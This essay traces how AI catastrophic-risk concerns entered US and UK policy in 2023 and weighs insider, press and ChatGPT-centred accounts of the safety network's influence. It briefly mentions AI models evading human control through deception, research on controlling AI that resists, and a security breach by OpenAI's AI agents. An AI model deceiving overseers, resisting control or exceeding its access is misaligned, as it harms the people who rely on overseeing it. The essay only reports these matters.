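# How AI Safety Concerns Reached Government: Three Competing Accounts

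## What governments did about AI in 2023, and who was already working on it

In 2023 governments began to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible cause of catastrophe. Until then, the fear that AI systems might escape human control or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction had occupied a fairly small circle of researchers, donors and think-tank staff. By the end of the year, President Joe Biden had signed a long executive order on AI, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most capable AI systems, and the majority leader of the US Senate had asked a room of scientists and executives to estimate the probability of doom. Observers and participants disagree about why this happened and whether that small circle deserves credit, blame or neither.

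### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (*ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, History.com, 2025). Two months later, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years.

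On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for new AI regulators, official tracking of very large computing facilities, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. No pause followed, although more than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

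On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for AI models above a certain level of capability. The transcript, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the senators were still far from thinking about extinction. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then said Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

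Two weeks later, on 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed (Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but no leader from Meta did.

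Within days Sunak was at the White House announcing a global summit on AI. In Washington the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, judged ordinary committee hearings inadequate and called a series of closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums. The guests at the first one, on 13 September, included Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders*, 2023). Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the executives loosely endorsed regulation but had little agreement on what it should look like. Eight more forums followed, on subjects from copyright and the workforce to national security. One of the nine, on 6 December, was about catastrophic risk. Schumer opened it by giving each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", slang for the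 probability that advanced AI ends in disaster, and their "p(hope)" (Miller, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, 2023). After the forums, the hosts left the regular committees to write the bills.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. Most of the eight principles at the front of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) concern matters such as workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights. But the definitions include "dual-use foundation models", meaning very large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The order gives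 three examples of such a risk: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

Two days later, delegates from the European Union and 28 countries, including China, met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to keep studying the risks together. The week before, Sunak had announced a British AI Safety Institute to examine and test new kinds of AI, while insisting that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

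The press at the time contrasted the two governments sharply. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) presents Sunak as preoccupied with doomsday and the White House as dealing with tangible problems. That fits the speeches, but the definition of dual-use models shows that the documents differed less than that. The article also quotes an early explanation of Sunak's concern from Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament. He said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was steering the EU's own AI law through Parliament and had reason to think little of the British effort, so his claim needs support from other sources.

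None of the American or British measures was a statute, but the EU was finishing a binding law that its officials had worked on for about five years. Biden's order also built on earlier work, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

### Who was there first

Organised worry about advanced AI goes back further still. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the first dedicated organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to 2000. For years the field was tiny and had few donors. Its growth owes much to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how their money and time can do the most good and spend them accordingly. EA's greatest embarrassment came in November 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by its most famous backer, Sam Bankman-Fried,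 collapsed. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month.

The largest funder of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy, has close ties to the movement. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff choose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional funding could achieve. One example is lead poisoning, which, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), kills around a million people a year and received no more than $15 million a year in philanthropic funding before a new joint fund started in 2024.

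The case for spending on AI uses the same questions plus the idea of existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but a terrible war from which people recovered would not. Because an existential catastrophe would also end the prospects of every later generation, many effective altruists think that even a small chance of one can outweigh large and certain harms in the present. Critics such as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dispute the premise. He called the focus on cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction" in an interview with Politico.

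Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in 2020, Luke Muehlhauser defined the target as "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser conceded that relatively few people in AI policy shared this focus, and found that understandable, since the issues were speculative and lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon. Several other organisations were at work on AI policy before 2023 or took it up that year:

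- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has analysed AI and security for policymakers since 2019. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced Open Philanthropy's backing for it under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University, studied how AI might develop and which policies would help, and brought new people into the field.
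- The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, campaigned in public for regulation. Fortune (2023) names the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and investor, among its founders.
- RAND, a policy research institute dating from the 1940s, took up catastrophic AI risk under Matheny, who became its chief executive after a period in the Biden White House. Its researchers testified to Congress on the subject in 2023.
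- The Horizon fellowship pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced its origin in 2022 to Open Philanthropy.

"Safety network" is shorthand for a loose group of funders, institutes, fellows and officials who worked on AI policy mainly out of concern about catastrophic risk. Its boundaries are unclear. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the fellowship does not select for belief in long-term AI risks, and an Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that many of its AI policy grantees do not share its worries about catastrophe. Methods also differed. The Future of Life Institute wanted headlines, whereas a fellow in a Senate office works mostly out of sight, which makes the fellow's influence much harder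 to trace.

### What counts as influence

Nearly all of these government actions came after ChatGPT, both public letters, and the safety network's establishment in Washington, so the order of events cannot show which of these mattered. It is useful to consider counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given actor's work.

Suppose the residents of a street petition the council for a pedestrian crossing, and the council builds one. The petitioners' claim to credit depends on what the council would have done without them. If it had already set aside the money and fixed the date, the petition changed nothing, however closely the crossing matches the request. If it had no such plans, the petition may have been decisive. The petition may also have had a smaller effect, if the council would otherwise have built the crossing three years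 later or painted stripes instead of installing traffic lights.

An actor can change whether a government acts, when it acts, and what the measure says. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. ChatGPT might fully explain why senators held a hearing in May 2023 without explaining why an executive order covered models that deceive their overseers. Likewise, a fellow can draft a clause of a bill without being the reason the bill exists.

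In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon connected the timing of policy with its content. He described three streams that flow through government largely independently. Problems come to officials' attention, often through a crisis. Specialists circulate proposals and may refine them for years with no prospect of success. Politics shifts with elections and the public mood. When a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics meet, a policy window opens, and advocates who have a proposal ready have a chance to get it adopted. Windows close quickly, because attention moves on or the people in office change.

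Muehlhauser's 2020 article opens with a case that fits this pattern. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it held more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and nobody could be sure who would end up with them. Ash Carter and colleagues had studied the danger with funding from two American foundations. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who by Nunn's account built a consensus among their fellow senators within about a month. The law that followed paid to dismantle thousands of warheads.

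The foundations may deserve only part of the credit. In its footnotes, Open Philanthropy quotes Carter's recollection that Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when the briefing took place. Carter stayed afterward to help draft the bill. The study may well have affected what the law said and how fast it passed, but the senators might have acted without it.

Critics of the safety network also saw 2023 as a brief chance to influence AI policy. Venkatasubramanian told Politico there was a sense that "we get one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. Such critics worried about whose proposals Congress would consider before then.

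### Three accounts of 2023

The groundwork account comes mostly from insiders. They hold that officials who suddenly needed advice turned to people and ideas that were already available, so research, training and contacts from before ChatGPT shaped what governments did in 2023.

Critics who hold the capture account say wealthy donors used the people and institutes they funded to turn AI policy towards their own concerns or interests. The critics say this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing and suited the leading AI companies.

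According to the ChatGPT account, governments acted because of the release of a startling product that anyone could try, and earlier safety advocacy made little difference. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, gave the simplest version of this account at the May hearing. He said the senators could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

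## The insiders' account: years of preparation

Some holders of the groundwork account described their method years before ChatGPT, so we can compare their plans with their later claims. The method has three steps. A donor pays for research and training before governments want either. Some of the people who benefit then take jobs in or near the offices where officials make decisions. When an event forces those officials to act, they can turn to advisers who already know the subject and may have proposals ready.

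### A method borrowed from other causes

The thinking began outside AI. In 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, was studying how donors had influenced policy. He consulted Steven Teles, a political scientist who had written about the foundations behind American conservatism. In a November post (GiveWell, 2013), Karnofsky suggested that building the capacity of interest groups over many years "may be something that philanthropy is uniquely well-suited to do".

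One example Karnofsky came across was the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, he quoted a description of the decades of work behind it, including a conspicuous failure in the early 1990s. Think tanks and advocacy groups had worked out the outlines of the reform well in advance and given presidential candidates a workable plan. Foundations had paid for roundtables that brought in small businesses and other groups that could block a bill. Karnofsky also thought money went further in policy than elsewhere. Spending on lobbying in the United States was about $3 billion a year, a tenth of what the world spent on global health aid, so a donor could become a significant player for much less.

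Open Philanthropy's *U.S. Policy*, an old page on its general approach, gives the same reasoning. Nobody can predict when a political opportunity will arise or how long it will last, so the funder makes long commitments and supports institutions that will be ready when one comes. The page lists criminal justice, farm animals, economic stabilisation, immigration and housing as causes, but not AI.

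Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, which he considered urgent by a philanthropist's standards. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed supporting people and organisations "in order to lay the groundwork for an uncertain future". His plans included fellowships and institutions for thinking through how governments should react to different developments.

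Karnofsky did not want new laws at that point. He wrote that regulation would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it might slow down useful, low-risk systems or drive research abroad. He also worried that his own future grantees, whose job would be to study the misuse of AI, would have a reason to attract as much attention to it as possible, and that this might lead to bad rules. He was still willing to pay for careful analysis of whether governments should intervene, even if the analysts argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

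### What Nunn-Lugar was supposed to show

By 2020 the grants had multiplied, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led the work on AI governance, explained the reasoning behind them in an Open Philanthropy statement that year. The statement opens with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991 on securing Soviet nuclear weapons, an example that includes all three steps of the groundwork account. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for the research, Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter to meet Senators Nunn and Lugar, and Carter was available when they needed a bill.

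The attraction for a donor is obvious, because the federal government went on to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem. By 2013 the programme had eliminated 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles, and President Obama had called it one of the country's "smartest and most successful national security programs".

Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that he was using Nunn-Lugar only as an example of technology policy that greatly reduced a catastrophic risk. He did not mean that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons or that arms control for AI was urgent.

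A more important difference for 2023 is that in 1991 the weapons already existed, and securing them was clearly better than leaving them where thieves or hostile states might get them. The senators had to be convinced that the danger was pressing and that a workable remedy existed. Muehlhauser and his colleagues were preparing for a technology that did not yet exist and were unsure which remedies would make things worse.

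### Why the funder hesitated over particular laws

Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards.

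In a footnote, Muehlhauser worked out how much this kind of doubt costs. He imagined two grants of $1 million each and measured their results in units of social benefit:

| | Grant that can only fail | Grant that can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no effect | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of 100 units of benefit | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of 100 units of harm | 0% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | 40 units | 20 units |
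| Cost per expected unit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The expected benefit is the average result if the funder could make the same grant many times. For the grant that can only fail, it is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units. For the grant that can backfire, the funder also subtracts the expected harm of 0.2 × 100, which leaves 20 units. The risky grant has half the expected benefit, even though it has the same chance of success and is twice as likely to do great good as great harm. If its chance of harm rose to 40 percent, its expected benefit would be zero.

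Open Philanthropy practises "hits-based giving", its term for accepting many failures in return for a few very large successes. A harmful grant is worse than a failed one because it cancels out a success elsewhere as well as losing the money. The funder also requires a minimum expected benefit per dollar, and a grant whose value has fallen by half may no longer meet it. Muehlhauser added that he had run into the problem more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical AI safety research.

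This doubt was a reason to build a field rather than press for particular laws. A donor who funds a campaign to license AI companies has to decide first that they should be licensed. A donor who pays to train an analyst in 2020 can leave that question to the analyst, who can answer it later when more is known.

Much of the money therefore went to research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. Open Philanthropy also paid for scholarships, career advice, and training and advice for governments and companies. It supported the few specific goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for making sure an advanced AI system will behave as intended. But Muehlhauser admitted that there was no concrete list of such goals, because Open Philanthropy's expectations were still changing too much.

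His statement lists 37 grants going back to 2015, 17 of them from 2020 alone. The recipients include Dafoe's group at Oxford and established Washington institutions such as the Center for a New American Security and the Wilson Center. Well before ChatGPT, then, Open Philanthropy was paying for AI work at places officials already knew.

However, a donor who funds field-building still can't be sure whether the effect will be good or bad. If a donor trains a group of people who share a worry, many of them will eventually press for measures that reflect it, and those measures may be mistaken. Karnofsky had recognized this in 2016. The donor will also have less control over policy, because others will be choosing it.

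### Dafoe's case for people over plans

That same year, Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published a fuller theory of how such research influences events. The theory does not independently confirm Muehlhauser's views, because Open Philanthropy had been funding Dafoe's work since 2017 and Dafoe thanks Muehlhauser for his comments.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) expects that a general, a chief executive or a head of state will at some point make a very important choice about AI. Researchers can help by building up "assets" that make a good choice more likely. These include written answers to policy questions, competent advisers, the advisers' credibility and connections, and a shared understanding of the risks.

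Many people judge research only by its written results, which Dafoe calls the product model. This model suits a project such as a Covid-19 vaccine, where everybody knows what the researchers are supposed to produce. Dafoe guessed that in AI governance about 80 percent of the value came from other effects of research: researchers become more competent, institutes train junior staff and find positions for them, and people with thoughtful views about long-term risks gain "intellectual authority and prestige." The figure has no data behind it, but his view explains why a funder might be content with a report that no official ever read if its author later advised officials.

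Dafoe's main example is the attempt to place nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, foresee the danger of an arms race. The negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have worked out beforehand, including espionage, relations with the Soviet Union and the character of individual negotiators. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch then distorted the plan and argued for it badly.

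Dafoe concluded from this that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". He thought planning would still be useful because it would produce experts who could form a plan "when the time comes". These experts would need broad knowledge, the ability to adapt it, and trusted access to the people with power "in the room".

This idea of readiness differs from the one in the story of the Affordable Care Act, where think tanks delivered a finished plan, and from Kingdon's theory, which depends on ready proposals. If a proposal was ready, the same idea should appear in an earlier paper and in the later law. If only people were ready, the evidence consists of job histories and private conversations, which makes a claim of influence much harder to confirm or refute.

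At the end of 2020, the field had some people but few settled proposals. GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates. Its *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance* described much of the field's work as "preparation for a constitutional moment", meaning a chance to create institutions that would last. But researchers still disagreed about what those institutions should do. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a 2022 overview, describes very little clarity on the questions that determine which goals to pursue. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, the introduction to a longer study of the same community, mentions disagreement over what to do in the near term.

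People did prepare before ChatGPT, and they recorded their reasons at the time. Their preparations are better evidence that they were ready to advise government than that they had a legislative programme. The Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in government offices, fits Dafoe's approach well.

### What insiders claimed afterwards

The earliest and boldest claims came in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), which the blogger Scott Alexander published in late November 2023, about a month after Biden signed the executive order. Effective altruists were then under attack over both FTX and the attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman, and Alexander responded with a list of the movement's achievements. He wrote that effective altruists had helped the Biden administration with the executive order ("probably, I have no secret knowledge") and had helped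 the British government create its Frontier AI Taskforce. He also credited them with founding the field of AI safety and with winning over the public, citing a poll in which 70 percent of American voters said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

His rule for the list was generous, counting any achievement that effective altruists had either funded or carried out. Because the rule measures participation, the list could include achievements that would have happened without them. He also admitted that he was conflating effective altruism with two overlapping groups, the rationalist community and people who fear that AI will end in doom.

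Alexander was more careful with his evidence on hens than with his evidence on government policy. His sources gave a total of 800 million hens that farms had agreed to move out of cages, and he halved the number because some of the campaigning groups had no connection to effective altruism. He made no such deduction for the executive order, and his entries on government policy have no footnotes. One of them instead cites Politico's charge that effective altruists had taken over Washington. Because Alexander relied on a critic's complaint as evidence of success, his account and Politico's are not independent evidence that the movement was powerful.

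Open Philanthropy's own claims are narrower. In October 2025, shortly before changing its name, it published a list of past successes, which now appears as Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The examples come under three headings:

- Under visibility, the funder names tests of whether AI models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which national AI safety institutes adopted. It also names the research group Epoch AI, whose data the British government has cited, and CSET's data on semiconductors and AI investment.
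- Under safeguards, it includes early research by Redwood Research on keeping AI systems under control even if they resist, which the UK AI Security Institute has also taken up. It also mentions policy research at RAND and the Center for a New American Security on securing AI hardware and models.
- Under capacity, it includes scholarships, a research programme called MATS, and online courses that had enrolled more than 4,500 people, some of whom now work at the United Nations or the British institute.

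The funder's list includes no statute or executive order. The funder also does not claim credit for the October 2022 US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, though it is proud of CSET's semiconductor data. The closest it comes to a policy result is that government institutes use its grantees' tests, and some of those institutes exist because of the events of 2023.

In March 2026, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, summarised its biggest successes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), under the heading "Early bets compound". The AI success he listed was that "seven years before the launch of ChatGPT" the organisation had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", but he named no AI law.

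Berger does name laws when he writes about housing. Coefficient Giving was the first major funder of the campaign to let American cities build more homes, and he credits its grantees with leading the way to City of Yes in New York and SB 79 in California. An AI law would have fitted easily into the same summary if he had thought it was as good an example.

GovAI's own *Annual Report 2024* (2025) claims that the people behind the first international report on AI risks and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI drew on its researchers' work and expertise. It also says that former fellows had found positions in the British science and technology department, the EU's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. Both claims concern the period after 2023, and the first does not establish how much GovAI's work influenced the people who drew on it.

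The two organisations now take credit for roughly what they planned in 2020, which was to support researchers, train people and develop useful tools. The claim of credit for the executive order comes from Alexander, who had no part in making the grants.

### How far to trust the claims

The writers chose the examples in all of these lists, which is a weakness, and Berger's account of MATS shows what this can hide. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a side project run by some students associated with Stanford, and the first full programme had five fellows. By 2026 the programme was taking about 100 scholars at a time, and it reports that more than 80 percent of its former participants work in AI safety and security. This growth is impressive, but Berger himself says that many of the most important grantees did not look promising at first. Without knowing what happened to the other grants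 that looked unpromising, a reader cannot tell whether the successes came from good judgement or from making many grants and having some luck.

Career figures also leave out what people would have done otherwise. GovAI did ask its former fellows about this, and on average they thought the three-month fellowship had sped up their careers by a year and increased their future impact by half. People tend to overestimate the value of something they worked hard to get. Even if the fellows' estimates are accurate, a year's acceleration suggests that many would have made similar progress later without the fellowship. The extra year could have been decisive if it put someone in the right office in the summer of 2023, but otherwise it made little difference.

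The field's growth after ChatGPT only partly supports the groundwork account. Applications for GovAI's fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to about 9,700 in 2024. The programme could take advantage of that interest because earlier donors had paid to set it up, but it could not have created a fourteenfold increase in one year by itself.

Funders have a financial reason to present their record well. The October 2025 list is part of an appeal to donors who could give at least $250,000 a year, and Berger's letter invites readers to apply for jobs. This doesn't make the examples false, but neither document was written to find out whether the grants had failed.

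Some policy groups, however, have little to gain from announcing that an effective altruist foundation made their success possible. Coefficient Giving explained in its appeal that a policy group's sources of money affect its influence, and that conservative groups, for instance, benefit from having recognisably conservative donors. Effective altruism's reputation has made such announcements even less attractive. An AFP report of November 2026, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), mentions a White House memo that accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". The president's adviser David Sacks had described organisations with ties to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, an important figure in the movement's early days, now keeps his distance from it.

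Because of this, it is hard to tell why Berger did not mention AI laws in the letter. The funder may have had no convincing example, or it may have had one and kept quiet to protect a grantee or an official. The public claims do not show which is true, and the fact that the funder did not claim credit is only weak evidence that it lacked influence.

Karnofsky had anticipated much of this difficulty in 2013. He looked for past cases in which donors had changed policy and found many claims of success, but none was easy to assess, and the largest were generally the hardest. In his example, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent about $700 million fighting smoking by funding research, young researchers, a national campaign and work in many states. The effort began in 1991, but the policies and smoking rates it targeted improved little until after 1996. If it led 10 million people to quit, it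 cost only about $70 per person. But Karnofsky had not checked the figures, and he saw no simple way to separate the foundation's influence from other causes. The groundwork account of AI policy describes a similarly slow, scattered effort, with far less time to observe the results.

Some of the doubts come from inside the movement. When Pablo (2023) shared Alexander's essay on the movement's online forum, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, replied that some of its arguments were weak. He agreed that effective altruists had done some very good things, but he did not think Alexander had shown that the movement was good for the world on balance. Surveys suggested that most of its leaders and most committed members considered catastrophic risks the most important cause. On their view, then, the work on malaria nets and hens could not show whether the movement was good on balance,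 and the argument had to rest mainly on the work where it was least certain whether the effect was good or bad. Alexander later admitted a mistake, and Lifland said this dealt with part of his criticism.

Berger's letter describes his early doubts that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and American policy. He has since changed his mind, mainly because AI has improved faster than he expected. That progress is a good reason to think his colleagues were right about the technology, but it is not evidence that their grants influenced governments.

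By the autumn of 2026, leading figures in the movement had decided to explain themselves more openly. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that the recent attacks had at least made people curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, was glad that the movement had no leader, though it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The strongest claim in eNCA's article comes from Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the movement's New York conference who had once found its interest in AI off-putting. He said that without the pioneers of AI safety, "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". This claim of counterfactual influence goes well beyond anything that Berger or GovAI has put in writing.

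## The press account: a donor-funded network

The best-known press investigation of these preparations, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, treats them as a problem. Politico published it on 13 October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed the executive order. Bordelon described many of the grants, fellowships and contacts that insiders were proud of, but he presented them as how one couple's money had reached the congressional offices working on AI rules. Critics on the left and right have since reused his facts.

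### From a fortune to a bill

Bordelon argues that a wealthy donor finances a foundation, the foundation makes grants to institutes, the institutes place people in government offices, and those people influence policy. His evidence is strong for the first steps but weak for the last, that these people influence policy.

The donors are Moskovitz and Tuna, and the foundation is Open Philanthropy. Bordelon reported these grants:

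| Recipient | Amount | Date | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch | Founding the think tank |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Further support |
| Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | The first group of fellows |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Support for the group that later organised the extinction statement |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
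| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Research on biosecurity |

CSET received about four-fifths of this money. Its spokesperson told Politico that CSET chose its own research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focused on harms AI was already causing. The total is therefore a poor measure of what Open Philanthropy spent on warnings about extinction. The RAND grants were more directly relevant to the debates of 2023, and Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both grants at his discretion. A RAND spokesperson said RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings.

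Horizon supplied a fellow working on AI or biosecurity to each of the three senators helping Schumer with AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Josh Hawley that AI companies should need licences, had a Horizon fellow who came to Congress straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows, including those at think tanks. That is very few people for Washington, but several worked for the senators most likely to write an AI law.

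### How a charity can pay a Senate aide

Politico explained that the arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. The host office gets a specialist without paying the salary. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements.

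Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a critic of the network, compared it to one that Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, had recently built in Washington. Fortune (2023) took Politico's findings as a reminder of how vulnerable the government is to special interests, and discussed them alongside record lobbying by the largest technology companies.

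Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. By that standard, Open Philanthropy should not have paid for AI fellows in Congress, whatever its motives. Stretton also objected to fellows drafting laws from which their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies matter to this second objection because they bear on whether it had something to gain.

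David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that appeared independent. His concern would apply even if every fellow gave excellent advice, because a senator who does not know who is paying an adviser cannot take the funder's possible influence into account.

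### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Money had passed in both directions between Moskovitz's circle and OpenAI. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company Moskovitz runs. A year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

The links to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky had once shared a home with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and was married to Daniela Amodei, the president. In September 2023 Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps govern the company.

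Nobody denied these facts, but the people involved disputed what they meant. Levine said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work that bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into his philanthropy. These are good answers to the charge that anyone was trying to get rich, but weaker answers to the worry that people who have funded, advised and married one another may come to see a company's interests as the public's.

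Moskovitz's promise also means his philanthropy will have more to spend if Anthropic does well. The connection between AI profits and safety funding has since become much larger. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) put the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies' stock market listings. But Stan also reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was funding Redwood Research, which had investigated a security breach by OpenAI's own AI agents. At least in this case, the funder's ties to the industry did not stop it from supporting scrutiny of a leading company.

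In 2023 the critics expected the companies to gain from licensing, because small competitors would struggle to meet the requirements. Levine argued that the burden would fall on the large firms. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked Congress to require licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in June that he opposed them because the policy "looks like picking winners".

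### From a desk to a law

Bordelon's final claim, that the fellows influenced policy, rests partly on evidence and partly on inference. Open Philanthropy told prospective fellows on its website that their work would include "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress. Photographs from the closed AI Insight Forum in September showed at least two Horizon fellows in the room, one from Rounds's office and one from Heinrich's. It is reasonable to conclude that fellows helped with AI policy, but Bordelon did not identify a clause that a fellow wrote or a senator who changed position on a fellow's advice.

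The offices gave him different answers:

- Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator made the decisions and that senior aides always supervised the fellow.
- Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.
- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that includes some AI research provisions. The committee later hired the fellow full-time.
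- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow from OpenAI was helping with the licensing plan, but insisted that the senator made independent decisions.
- Rounds's office did not reply.

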